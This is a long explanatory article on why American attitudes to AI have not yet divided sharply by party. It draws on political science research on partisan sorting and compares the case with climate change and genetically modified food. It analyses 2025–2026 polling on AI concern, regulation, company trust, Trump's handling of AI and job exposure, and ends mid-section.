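# Why attitudes to AI have not divided cleanly along party lines

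## How an issue comes to divide people by party

Republicans and Democrats in the United States disagree about abortion, guns, taxes and climate change, and for a time they disagreed about face masks. They have divided much less on artificial intelligence (AI). Voters in both parties worry about the technology, and they split clearly on only some questions about it. Whether this is an oddity or an early stage depends on how issues become partisan, which political scientists have studied for more than half a century.

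Partisan sorting is the process of people's views on an issue coming to match their party. The simplest measure of it is the party gap, which is the percentage of Republicans giving an answer minus the percentage of Democrats giving it. If 60% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats favor a law, the gap is +20; if the percentages are reversed, it is −20. A gap near zero can mean that nearly everyone agrees or that both parties are split about evenly. In the second case the issue is cross-cutting, meaning that it divides each party internally more than it divides the parties from each other. Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they vote or form political judgments. Many issues have a wide party gap but almost no salience, because people will give a pollster their party's answer on a subject they never think about.

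### Culture wars

A culture war is a lasting political conflict in which positions on moral and social questions serve as signs of group identity. The sociologist James Davison Hunter made the phrase common in America with a 1991 book and restated his argument in *The Enduring Culture War* (2006). He wanted to explain why a person's view of public money for the arts went along with their view of abortion, and their view of nuclear power with their view of gay rights. Social class explained very little of this, and education, age and sex did not explain much more. Meanwhile, Protestants, Catholics and Jews were forming alliances after centuries of division.

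Hunter argued that two moral visions underlay the separate quarrels. People with the orthodox vision take their standards from an authority beyond human experience, such as scripture, nature or tradition, and want continuity with the past. People with the progressive vision believe that standards are worked out from experience, and they value experiment and emancipation. On this account, a traditional Catholic has more in common politically with an Orthodox Jew than with a progressive Catholic, and a fight over a school textbook gets heated because it is also about what the country stands for.

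Many scholars answered that no such war existed. Paul DiMaggio and colleagues, whom Hunter quotes, found no dramatic polarization of public opinion on social issues except abortion, and the political scientist Morris Fiorina called the idea something between exaggeration and nonsense. Hunter's defense is that culture is more than the private opinions that surveys add up. He was describing institutions, activists and the leaders who supply the public language of a dispute, in which people's more qualified views tend to get lost. Both sides could be right, since organizations can fight bitterly over an issue on which most citizens hold mild or mixed opinions. A fight over AI among senators and lobbyists would therefore not show that voters had divided. Hunter's two visions also don't clearly put AI on either side. A progressive might welcome the experiment or see it as a new means of oppression,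 and a traditionalist might admire the achievement or fear for the family.

### Sorting, extremity and dislike

People often use "polarization" for three different things: parties whose members agree more among themselves, opinions that move to the extremes, and partisans who dislike each other. Fiorina's *The Political Parties Have Sorted* uses an imaginary electorate of 300 people to distinguish the first two. The table shows his numbers and the party gap, calculated as the difference between the two parties' shares of conservatives.

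| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives | +40 |
| Polarized only | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | none | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives | +40 |
| Sorted only | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives | +100 |
| Polarized and sorted | 150 liberals | none | 150 conservatives | +100 |

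An electorate can polarize until no moderates are left without widening the gap between the parties. Sorting, in which liberals and conservatives move into opposite parties, can more than double that gap even if the numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives stay the same. Fiorina argues that the American public has mostly sorted since the 1970s, with no real decline in the size of the middle, while Congress has both sorted and polarized.

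Alan Abramowitz, another political scientist, thinks this understates the public's part in polarization. In *America's Polarized Public* (The American Interest, 2013), a reply to Fiorina, he calls sorting and polarization two sides of the same phenomenon and says the change reaches a large majority of Americans, not just a few activists. Fiorina himself cites one statistical analysis that found the two processes about equally important by 2008. The dispute is hard to settle for ideology as a whole but easier for a single issue, because one can check separately whether fewer people hold middle positions and whether the gap between the parties has grown.

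Dislike of the other party, which researchers call affective polarization, can grow without any change of opinion on policy. The usual measure is a "feeling thermometer" on which people rate each party from 0 to 100 degrees. Average ratings of the opposing party have fallen steadily since the late 1980s, while ratings of people's own party have barely changed. In *What About Affective Polarization?*, Fiorina (2024) doubts that these ratings reflect hatred. About a fifth of Democrats and a quarter of Republicans have told pollsters they would be upset if their child married into the other party, up from around 5% in 1960. But when the political scientist Eitan Hersh asked baseball fans in the northeast about a child marrying a fan of a rival team, 17 to 20% also objected. In other studies, paying people for correct answers eliminated nearly half of their partisan errors about plain facts.

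Some part of any party gap in a poll comes from people expressing loyalty to their party rather than their own views, so small gaps need careful interpretation. Experiments reviewed in *The evolving study of political polarization* also show that people follow their party's position whether the argument for it is strong or weak. If people repeat a position out of loyalty for long enough, it can become part of what it means to belong to the party.

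### From leaders to voters

Division by party usually starts when leaders of the two parties take distinct positions on an issue and the media report them. Partisans who follow politics closely then adopt their party's position, and eventually people can tell which side someone is on from their view of the issue.

The process starts with a party cue, which is a signal from a party's leaders or media to supporters about which position is the party's. The standard account of how cues work comes from the political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his account, people differ enormously in how closely they follow politics, and those who follow it closely receive more messages. They tend to accept the messages that come from leaders they trust, and they answer pollsters' questions from whatever accepted messages come to mind. It follows, against common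 sense, that the best-informed citizens should be the most divided by party, even though they are the best equipped to argue with their leaders.

Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, plots a 2008 survey of registered voters on eight issues, including taxes, the Iraq war, abortion and handguns, and finds that Republicans and Democrats are furthest apart among the people who know most about politics. Zaller asks what logic connects abortion to tax rates and concludes that much of the consistency across issues is "conventional and mechanical". He concedes that the survey alone cannot rule out the more charitable explanation, that informed people reason from their values to the same positions.

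The timing of opinion change is better evidence, and racial desegregation is the classic case. Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, scored every member of Congress on racial votes from 1945 to 1980 and compared the party averages with national surveys. In 1945 the Republicans were the more liberal party on race. The 1958 elections replaced many liberal northern Republicans in the Senate with liberal Democrats, and the voting record began to shift the next year. The public had not yet noticed in 1960, when 22.7% of survey respondents said the Democrats were more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing, 21.3% said the Republicans were, and 55.9% saw no difference. The first sign of sorting among ordinary voters came in 1963, and in the statistical model the public trails the Senate by four years.

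Carmines and Stimson also tested the steps between a change in Congress and a change in the public. Voters have to see that the parties differ, and then care enough for it to change how they feel about the parties. Compared with a baseline that predicted public sorting only from its own past values, Senate and House votes together reduced the unexplained variation by 34%. Feelings toward the parties reduced it by 57%. With feelings in the model, neither the votes in Congress nor the clarity of the parties' positions added anything, which suggests that both work only through feelings. The evidence is thin because it comes from fifteen surveys, assumes no change in the years between elections, and covers a single issue with a longer and more painful history than almost any other in American politics. Even so, the order of events is hard to explain if voters led and politicians followed.

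Sorting on race kept growing through the 1970s, after the subject had dropped off the political agenda. Carmines and Stimson attribute this largely to generational turnover, as new voters chose a party whose racial position was already clear. Opinion on abortion divided by party more slowly. Fiorina notes that delegates to the two parties' conventions had begun to diverge before *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, but Democrats and Republicans in the public did not clearly separate until after 1992. Throughout those decades, the average American supported legal abortion in about four of the six circumstances that the survey lists. The division over COVID-19 was much faster. Face masks had no partisan meaning in 2019, but *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* recounts that during the pandemic, people's willingness to wear a mask or get vaccinated came to depend on what their party recommended.

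Zaller's later essay retracts some of the claims in his 1992 book. He now gives the leading role to "policy demanders", the interest groups and activists who attach themselves to a party and press it to adopt their cause. He accepts evidence from the political scientist Gabriel Lenz that voters who adopt an opinion from their leaders give it little weight when they vote. He also thinks politicians often take positions they expect the public to want, guessing at opinions that polls have not yet detected, so a leader's cue may partly reflect the public's own views. If so, leaders who sense strong feeling among their own voters will hesitate to take a position against it.

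### Who gets which side

None of this explains why a party ends up on one side of a new issue and not the other. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, tested how much of it is chance. They recruited equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, 4,581 people across two experiments, and randomly assigned them to ten separate groups, or "worlds", without their knowing that the other worlds existed. Participants said whether they agreed with statements on up to twenty unfamiliar matters that might one day become controversial. In two worlds, people answered with no information about others' responses. In the other eight, each person could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with a statement, and each answer updated what the next person in that world saw.

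The eight worlds differed far more than they should have if the parties' values decided who took which side. In the first experiment, of 2,271 people, the party more likely to agree in one world was the party more likely to disagree in another on 13 of the 20 items. For an item and two worlds picked at random, the chance that the parties had switched sides was 49%, about what chance alone would produce. The divisions were also larger than in the worlds without information. Among people with a strong party identity, the average difference between the parties was 29 percentage points, up from 10.

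The first few people to answer strongly influenced how the parties divided. The party difference among the first ten correlated at 0.67 with the difference among everyone who answered later, while the difference in the worlds without information correlated with it at only 0.18. Squared, these correlations account for roughly 45% and 3% of the variation. Unrelated opinions also became grouped by party. In one world, Republicans backed the statements on great books, obedience and gas engines, while Democrats backed those on licensed jurors, group loyalty and robot lawyers.

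Of the named items, the one about robot lawyers is the closest to AI. It shows that a party can adopt a position on automating a profession with very little to go on, but we can't infer from one item in one world which party would do so outside the laboratory. The second experiment gives another reason for caution about the coin-toss reading. In it, 2,310 people saw the same statements but first had to explain their party's leaning and predict, for a chance at $100, which party would agree more. Thinking about the content made people follow the early movers less. The early movers' correlation fell to 0.42, and the worlds without information became the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.69. Macy and colleagues conclude that sides become unpredictable when social influence is stronger than an issue's own appeal.

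The researchers had also chosen the items for their unfamiliarity and excluded news coverage, advertising, interest groups and conversation. Some of these influences would strengthen a cascade once it began, while others would give people grounds for an opinion before any cascade reached them. That second effect could be large for a technology that may change people's jobs or raise their electricity bills.

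### Climate change and modified food

Climate change went through the whole sequence within about twenty years. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In July 1997 Democrats and Republicans in the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. That year, about half of each party told the polling company Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun.

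Party leaders then took opposing sides. Al Gore, the Democratic vice president, helped to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions, and became the best-known American campaigner on the subject. George W. Bush, a Republican, rejected the treaty in 2001. Environmental groups worked mainly with one party and fossil fuel companies mainly with the other. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats but only about four in ten Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun, a party gap of roughly −35 on a question about physical fact. In Zaller's survey from the same year, views on warming already lined up with views on other issues. Among the best-informed quarter of voters, 63% of those who wanted to pull out of Iraq favored government action on warming, compared with 11% of those who wanted to stay. When the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap emissions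 in 2009, eight Republicans voted for it.

Genetically modified food had many of the same features, but it divided people very little by party. It involved a new technology, large corporations, a scientific consensus that much of the public did not share, and activists on both sides. In a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, about four in ten Republicans and four in ten Democrats said that such food was worse for health than other food. The gap between the parties was close to zero and each party was split internally, which makes this a cross-cutting issue in the strict sense.

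Party leaders had given voters no clear cue on genetically modified food. Farming matters to both parties, and two farm-state senators, Pat Roberts, a Republican from Kansas, and Debbie Stabenow, a Democrat from Michigan, negotiated the national labeling law that Barack Obama signed in 2016, which overrode a stricter Vermont law. Opponents of the food also came from both parties, some out of environmental conviction and some out of distrust of big companies or government experts, and no presidential nominee built a campaign on their objections. It may also matter that worried shoppers could buy something else, while nobody can opt out of a climate policy that way.

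### What makes sorting likely

The cases suggest that an issue divides people by party under several conditions. Each party's leaders have to agree among themselves before their voters can tell where the party stands. On race, liberal and southern Democrats fought for six years over the direction of their party, and the public divided by party only as the liberals won. Leaders then have to keep raising the issue. Carmines and Stimson stress that most issues lie dormant most of the time, because the public attends to very few at once. Organized groups speed up the division when each is allied with a single party, as with energy and the environment, and slow it when the same industry has allies in both. A new issue also divides people more easily if it resembles an old one. Climate policy meant regulation and taxes, on which the parties had long-standing positions, so voters could infer where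 each party would stand on climate.

Strong public feeling is a less straightforward condition. Party cues have no effect without it, but in the desegregation study the feeling that matters is toward the parties, not worry about the issue itself. People who fear for their own job or their own child have a reason for their opinion that doesn't come from any politician. Zaller thinks most Americans relate to politics in a similar way, through their finances, their group or one narrow concern, and that leaders find such opinions hard to change. Strong feeling about AI could therefore speed up sorting by party if voters came to blame one party for what worries them, or hold it back for as long as they blamed the companies or both parties equally.

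Even with a full list of conditions, researchers have difficulty predicting which issues will divide people by party. Carmines and Stimson write that issue evolutions are almost unknowable beforehand, even though they look inevitable afterwards, and the experiment by Macy and colleagues supports this view.

### The American setting

The two parties that might divide over AI are the Republicans, broadly conservative and traditionally friendlier to business, and the Democrats, broadly liberal and readier to regulate. Since January 2025 the Republican president, Donald Trump, has put the federal government firmly behind the AI industry. On his first day back in office he revoked the order on AI safety that his Democratic predecessor, Joe Biden, had signed in 2023. In July 2025 his administration published a plan to speed up AI development and the construction of data centers, the large buildings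 of computers that train or run AI systems and draw heavily on local power and often water. That December he ordered federal lawyers to challenge state laws on AI. Using federal law or policy to block or override state laws in this way is called preemption. A president's stand is about as strong a party cue as American politics offers, and this one bears on several disputes: whether AI will take jobs, who should bear the costs of the data centers, whether Washington or the states should regulate the companies, how chatbots affect children, and whether very capable systems could cause a catastrophe.

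## What polls show about party and AI

Republicans and Democrats worry about AI in nearly equal numbers, even though Trump's backing for the AI industry is a strong party cue. They disagree more about the people and institutions in charge of the technology.

### Worry about the technology

Pew, which has the longest record, has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2021, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) puts that share at 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Republicans had been the more concerned party since Pew began asking the question, but their share fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. As concern rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans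 over those two years, the Republican share went from 13 points above the Democratic share to 1 point below it.

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of all adults who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Almost the whole rise came between 2022 and 2023, soon after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared. Concern grew by 15 points from 2021 to 2023 among both Democrats and the public as a whole, so it must have grown by about as much among Republicans. The total hardly moved after 2023 because Republicans became less concerned while Democrats became more concerned.

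By 2025 each party was split about in half, so the question was cross-cutting in the same strict sense as genetically modified food. But we can't tell from a gap of −1 in a single year whether the parties have settled at the same level or are switching places. The Pew figure for June 2026 doesn't help, because McClain and Park break it down by age, not by party.

Other 2026 polls suggest that the parties did swap places, with Democrats now slightly more wary of AI than Republicans. YouGov (2026), polling for *The Economist* at the end of May, found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a party gap of −5. Among Republicans, 46% expected AI to affect their own lives for the better and 28% for the worse, while more Democrats expected a change for the worse than for the better. The Harris Poll, which surveys the reputations of well-known companies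 each year with the news outlet Axios, also found Republicans a little warmer toward AI. Axios reported in 2026 that 44% of Republicans had a more positive opinion of AI than a year earlier, compared with 35% of Democrats, and that 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected it to harm their careers and wages.

Republican opinion of AI also changes considerably over time. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) tracks net favorability, the percentage with a favorable view of AI minus the percentage with an unfavorable one. Among Republicans it was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 and +15 in early October. Between the last two readings, Trump held a summit with technology executives and argued that AI companies should regulate themselves, but Republicans may not have been following his lead. 59% of Americans had heard little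 or nothing about the order he signed to rename AI "Super Intelligence", and the public as a whole also became more favorable that month. The favorable share of Republicans rose by only 7 points, from 47% to 54%, and sampling error in a subgroup could account for much of that rise.

Majorities of both parties agree that AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, surveyed Americans in late September 2026, shortly after the heads of several leading AI companies had called for a slowdown and Trump had rejected one. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many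 said the same of protecting workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans agree on protecting workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pew's surveys also show worry growing over 2026. In its mid-October survey of 5,273 adults, more people than in earlier Pew surveys worried that AI was moving too fast, and many more expected it to harm the environment and schools (Park, 2026, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*).

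Small party gaps in any of these polls deserve little weight. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 1,066 Democrats and 669 Republicans, with margins of error of 4.3 and 4.7 points. The margin for the difference between the parties is the square root of the sum of the squares of those two margins, or about 6.4 points. In a poll of that size, a party gap of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

### Governments and companies

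Pew found much wider party gaps when it asked whom people trusted to regulate AI. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats said they trusted the United States to do so effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats, so Democrats were more likely to trust the EU than their own country. Large majorities of both parties distrusted China, 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats.

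Americans' confidence in their government to regulate AI depends heavily on who is president. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares a survey from 2024, when Biden was president, with one of 5,119 adults in February 2026. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By 2026 the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. The change of president easily explains why confidence rose in one party and fell in the other. AI also became much more capable over the same period, but that would not explain why the parties moved in opposite directions.

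Loyalty to a president explains only part of these results. Most Republicans still lacked confidence in federal regulation under a Republican president, and Democrats shifted by 20 points, compared with 9 for Republicans. Democrats also had a policy reason to lose confidence. A voter who wanted strict AI rules, and saw Trump revoke Biden's safety order and go after state laws, could lose confidence in federal regulation regardless of Trump's party. Such a voter could also trust the EU because its AI law is much stricter than any US federal AI law in force. The Pew surveys can't separate party loyalty from a preference for strict rules.

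Views of AI companies have also divided by party. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the figures were 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats. The figure for the whole public was 59% both times. This is close to the pure sorting in Fiorina's imaginary electorate, where overall opinion stays the same but becomes more closely aligned with party.

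The party gap also widened in the Harris Poll's reputation scores. In 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, and by 2026 the difference was 12 points. The gap grew for the chipmaker Nvidia and for Meta, X and TikTok as well. John Gerzema, the Harris Poll's chief executive, said that apart from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, the AI firms had "all shifted to the right".

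Party cues alone don't easily explain attitudes to Anthropic. Early in 2026 it refused to let the government use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, which infuriated the Trump administration. Yet the two parties' scores for the company were only 1 point apart, when party cues would be expected to turn Republicans against it and Democrats toward it. Perhaps the quarrel canceled out goodwill that Republicans would otherwise have shown Anthropic, as they did its competitors. Or perhaps few people followed the quarrel. Navigator Research found in October that 83% of Americans were unfamiliar with Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Anthropic ranked 15th of the 100 companies for overall reputation and OpenAI 68th, and Axios notes that AI companies with narrower partisan gaps generally scored higher. Some of that is arithmetic, since a company that loses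 one party's goodwill loses points with about half the public.

Even answers to a factual question can differ by party when the question names countries. Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI. Among Republicans, 17% said the United States and 30% said China, compared with 9% and 43% of Democrats. The question doesn't require a view about regulation, and few respondents can have had much information about the answer. Both parties more often put China ahead, but Democrats did so by a far larger margin, at a time when a Republican president was promising American dominance.

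### How much party accounts for

The party gap doesn't tell us how much of the disagreement among Americans lies between the parties and how much lies inside them. For that, one can calculate the share of variation that party accounts for. Score every "yes" as 1 and every "no" as 0. If a fraction p of all respondents say yes, the variance of the scores, which is the standard measure of how spread out they are, is p(1 − p). Now suppose there are two parties of equal size, in which fractions p1 and p2 say yes. The overall average p is halfway between them, so each party's average lies (p1 − p2)/2 from it, and the variance between the parties is that distance squared. Dividing the second variance by the first gives

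share of variation = (p1 − p2)² / (4p(1 − p)).

The result is zero if the parties answer alike, and 100% if everyone in one party says yes and nobody in the other does.

For concern about AI in 2025, p1 is 0.50, p2 is 0.51 and p is 0.505, so party accounts for 0.0001 divided by 0.9999, or 0.01%, of the variation in answers. Knowing someone's party was essentially no help in predicting their answer. For trust in the United States to regulate AI, where the parties' figures were 54% and 36%, the share is 0.0324 divided by 0.99, or about 3%. Party is a much better predictor of approval of Trump as president. In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute (2026), a research group that argues for regulating advanced AI, 81% of Republicans and 5% of Democrats approved of his performance, so party accounts for about 59% of the variation.

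Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports a November 2025 survey that covers both AI and the older argument over government regulation of business. The progressive advocacy group asked 2,257 likely voters which of two concerns about regulating AI worried them more, then asked a similar question about regulating business in general. On AI, 71% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans chose the same answer. On business, 65% of Democrats chose one answer, while 61% of Republicans and only 27% of Democrats chose the other.

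The table applies the formula to these questions.

| Question and year | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI, 2023 | 59% | 46% | +13 | 1.7% |
| More concerned than excited about AI, 2025 | 50% | 51% | −1 | 0.01% |
| AI is advancing too quickly, 2026 | 66% | 71% | −5 | 0.3% |
| Opinion of AI has improved in the past year, 2026 | 44% | 35% | +9 | 0.8% |
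| Majority answer on regulating AI, 2025 | 62% | 71% | −9 | 0.9% |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies, 2024 | 60% | 59% | +1 | 0.01% |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies, 2026 | 53% | 65% | −12 | 1.5% |
| Little or no confidence in government on AI, 2024 | 70% | 54% | +16 | 2.7% |
| Little or no confidence in government on AI, 2026 | 61% | 74% | −13 | 1.9% |
| Trusts the US to regulate AI, 2025 | 54% | 36% | +18 | 3.3% |
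| Trusts the EU to regulate AI, 2025 | 33% | 54% | −21 | 4.5% |
| Republicans' main worry about regulating business, 2025 | 61% | 27% | +34 | 12% |
| Approves of Trump as president, 2026 | 81% | 5% | +76 | 59% |

Squaring makes modest gaps look tiny. A gap of 18 points could decide an election fought on the subject, but it becomes 3% when squared. The measure also leaves out independents and doesn't show the direction of a gap, so the reversal in confidence in the government is barely visible in the last column. It is best read alongside the party gap.

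On the whole, the parties divide least on questions about the technology itself, which people can answer from what they have seen of chatbots, schools or their own work. Questions that name a government or a president bring in partisan feelings people already have. The pattern isn't perfect, since party accounted for about as much of the variation in plain concern about AI in 2023 as in distrust of AI companies in 2026. Still, every AI question in the table divides the parties far less than the question about regulating business. The strongest comparison comes from Demand Progress, which asked the same people about both AI and business regulation over the same two days. Many Republicans who give their party's usual answer on regulation evidently don't carry it over to AI.

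Some Republicans and Democrats no doubt say they are "more concerned than excited" for different reasons. A Republican could be thinking of machines that displace human judgment, and a Democrat of billionaires. But the agreement extends to what the government should do. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach. Groups that campaign for rules may word their questions to get such results, but media pollsters also find strong demand for regulation. In a Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). The poll covered voters of all kinds, not just Fox News's largely conservative audience.

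### Trump's ratings on AI

A question about Trump's handling of AI ought to involve party loyalty more directly than any question about the technology. His ratings were poor in all five polls below, though the figures vary. Puck (2026), a news outlet that commissions regular polls of voters, found in July that 30% approved of his handling of AI, 47% disapproved and 22% were unsure. In September, UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that 23% said he had handled it well and 57% said he had handled it poorly, up 7 points since March. Disapproval was 67% in the AP-NORC poll later that month. Navigator Research found 33% approving and 52% disapproving in October, and EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a November Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 26% of registered voters approved.

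In June, the AI Policy Institute put Trump's rating as president at 40% approval and 57% disapproval, with 3% unsure. If its sample is like the one behind Puck's figures from the following month, at least 10 in every 100 voters approved of Trump as president but did not say they approved of his record on AI. That is a quarter of his supporters. At least 10 in every 100 disapproved of him as president but did not say they disapproved of his record on AI. Both groups would make the party gap on AI narrower than the 76-point gap on his presidency as a whole. Naming Trump in the question brings in party loyalty, but a fair number of voters on each side had not yet applied that loyalty to AI.

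### Which party voters trust

Three polls from the autumn of 2026 differed on which party voters trust on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll had the Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%, within the margin of error (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Within days, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a "significant advantage" for the Democrats. At the start of October, Navigator Research found that 32% trusted the Democrats and 23% trusted "Trump and Republicans".

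The answer options explain a good deal of this. Navigator Research reports that 44% trusted neither side or were unsure, while only 18% did not pick a party in the New York Times/Siena poll. Many people avoid choosing a party when a poll lets them. In a spring NBC News poll covered by The Washington Times (2026), 33% of registered voters said neither party was good on AI policy and another 24% saw little difference between them. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, nearly all picked one, 51% the Democrats and 46% the Republicans.

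That near tie came mostly from people choosing their own party. In the Fox News poll, 84% of Republicans chose the Republican Party and 13% chose the Democrats. If Democrats crossed over at the same rate, party would account for about half of the variation in the answers. That would be close to the figure for approval of Trump and more than ten times the figure for any AI question in the table. Voters who agree that AI is moving too fast will still choose their own party if they have to name one.

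The option not to choose a party can't be the whole explanation, because the leads differ even among people who chose one. They split 51% to 49% for the Republicans in the New York Times/Siena poll and 58% to 42% for the Democrats in Navigator Research's. The wording may matter, since Navigator Research named Trump alongside his party and most of its respondents disapproved of his record on AI. Navigator Research is also a Democratic-aligned project that advises progressives on their message, so its wording and results both call for some caution.

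That suspicion doesn't fit Rasmussen Reports, which pays for its own polls and has a reputation for results that favor Republicans. It surveyed 1,074 likely voters by telephone and online on September 16, 17 and 20. Of these, 64% said the government needed to regulate AI, and 26% wanted it to stay out of the way and let the free market decide. Respondents who have just weighed regulation against the free market may think of AI as a regulatory matter, which would help the Democrats. A sample of likely voters can also differ from one of all registered voters or all adults, particularly in a midterm year when the president's opponents are eager to vote. The news was also changing quickly. The New York Times/Siena poll came out on September 15, during a public argument over whether to slow AI down, and Rasmussen Reports began interviewing the next day.

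The safest conclusion from the season's polls is probably AP-NORC's finding later that month that few Americans think either party has an advantage on AI. The New York Times/Siena poll suggests one reason, which is that voters did not extend their general party preference to AI. Democrats led on every other issue it covered, by 7 points on the economy and on immigration, 8 on the cost of living and 10 on the deficit. Navigator Research found that 44% had no preferred party on AI, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration, issues on which the parties have had decades to make their positions understood.

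## Whose work AI affects, and how that cuts across the parties

Economic interest often decides which side of an issue a party takes. Climate policy threatened coal miners and oil workers, many of them in states that were becoming more Republican, so Republican politicians could protect their own voters by opposing it. Neither party has such a clear interest in AI, because the people who could lose work to it vote for both. A party that tried to defend all of them would also offend supporters who expect to gain from the technology.

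### Which jobs AI could change

Exposure is the degree to which AI could do or change the tasks in a person's job. Researchers usually measure it by splitting an occupation into tasks, judging whether AI could do each one or speed it up, and combining the judgments into a score. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023), one of the best-known of these studies, counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it took with no loss of quality. If six of a bookkeeper's ten equally important tasks met that test, the job would score 0.6 in the simplest version of the measure. The paper estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and that about 19% had at least half.

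Writers, translators, accountants and programmers score high on measures like this, while roofers, dishwashers and mechanics score low. AI has improved greatly since 2023, so the original scores are probably too low now, and they never covered robots or driverless vehicles. A high score also does not mean that a worker will lose out. A lawyer with software that drafts contracts might take on more clients or lose the job to a colleague who uses the same software.

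Many of the high-scoring jobs require a degree, and graduates lean Democratic. In *The political geography of AI exposure*, a study for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) found that 62 of the 100 most exposed US counties voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election. They attribute this to the kinds of jobs found in Democratic places, not to ideology. Those 62 counties hold 75% of the combined population of the 100, according to Fortune (2026). The most exposed counties thus clearly lean Democratic, but 38 of them voted Republican. Democratic counties also have many Republican voters. A county that votes 60% Democratic has two Republican voters for every three Democratic ones, and the exposed workers could be any of them.

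Many office jobs exposed to AI don't require a degree. Most secretaries, bookkeepers and customer service agents are women, and *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) found that women tend to work in more exposed occupations than men. White women without degrees mostly vote Republican and Black women overwhelmingly vote Democratic, so clerical workers include many voters from each party. Truck drivers face a different kind of AI, the driverless vehicle. Most of them are men without degrees, and White men without degrees are among the most Republican groups in the electorate. In a roundup of surveys, GeekWire reports that technology workers welcome AI on the job, while transportation workers oppose it.

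### Who uses AI at work

If party shaped how people respond to AI, the effect might show in whether they use it. Bloom and Makridis (2026) tested this in *The Politics of AI* with the Gallup Workforce Panel, a repeated survey of American workers. In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans said they used AI frequently at work. Democrats also used it for a wider range of tasks. An earlier version of the paper put the figures for the previous quarter at 27.8% and 22.5%, so frequent use had grown by more than 2 points in each party while the gap stayed at about 5 points.

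The economists then compared Democrats and Republicans with the same level of education, and the difference in AI use became too small to distinguish from chance. When they also compared people in the same occupations and industries, Republicans used AI more often. Democrats use AI more because they more often have degrees, hold jobs in which it is useful and work for organizations that encourage it.

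This is good evidence that being a Democrat doesn't itself lead people to use AI. It is weaker evidence about what politicians will do, because if Democrats hold more of the exposed jobs, Democratic leaders answer to more voters whose jobs are exposed. But the difference between the parties is small even before adjustment. By the formula used earlier for the party gap, party accounts for only about 0.3% of the variation in frequent use.

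People who use AI also don't necessarily approve of it. Some use it because their employer tells them to, and others because they are afraid of falling behind. In the February 2026 Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, adults under 30 and upper-income adults were equally likely to use chatbots, at 66%. Yet 48% of the young adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 33% of the upper-income group. Republicans and Democrats used chatbots at almost the same rate, 49% and 50%, so a difference in experience with chatbots can't explain much of any disagreement between them.

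### Beliefs about who gains and who loses

One large survey suggests that economic beliefs about AI did line up with party. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) starts from research on trade, where self-interest predicts opinion poorly. People who believe trade brings efficiency and benefits consumers are less protectionist, whatever their own economic position. People's beliefs about AI's economic effects might therefore shape their attitudes to it more than how exposed their own jobs are.

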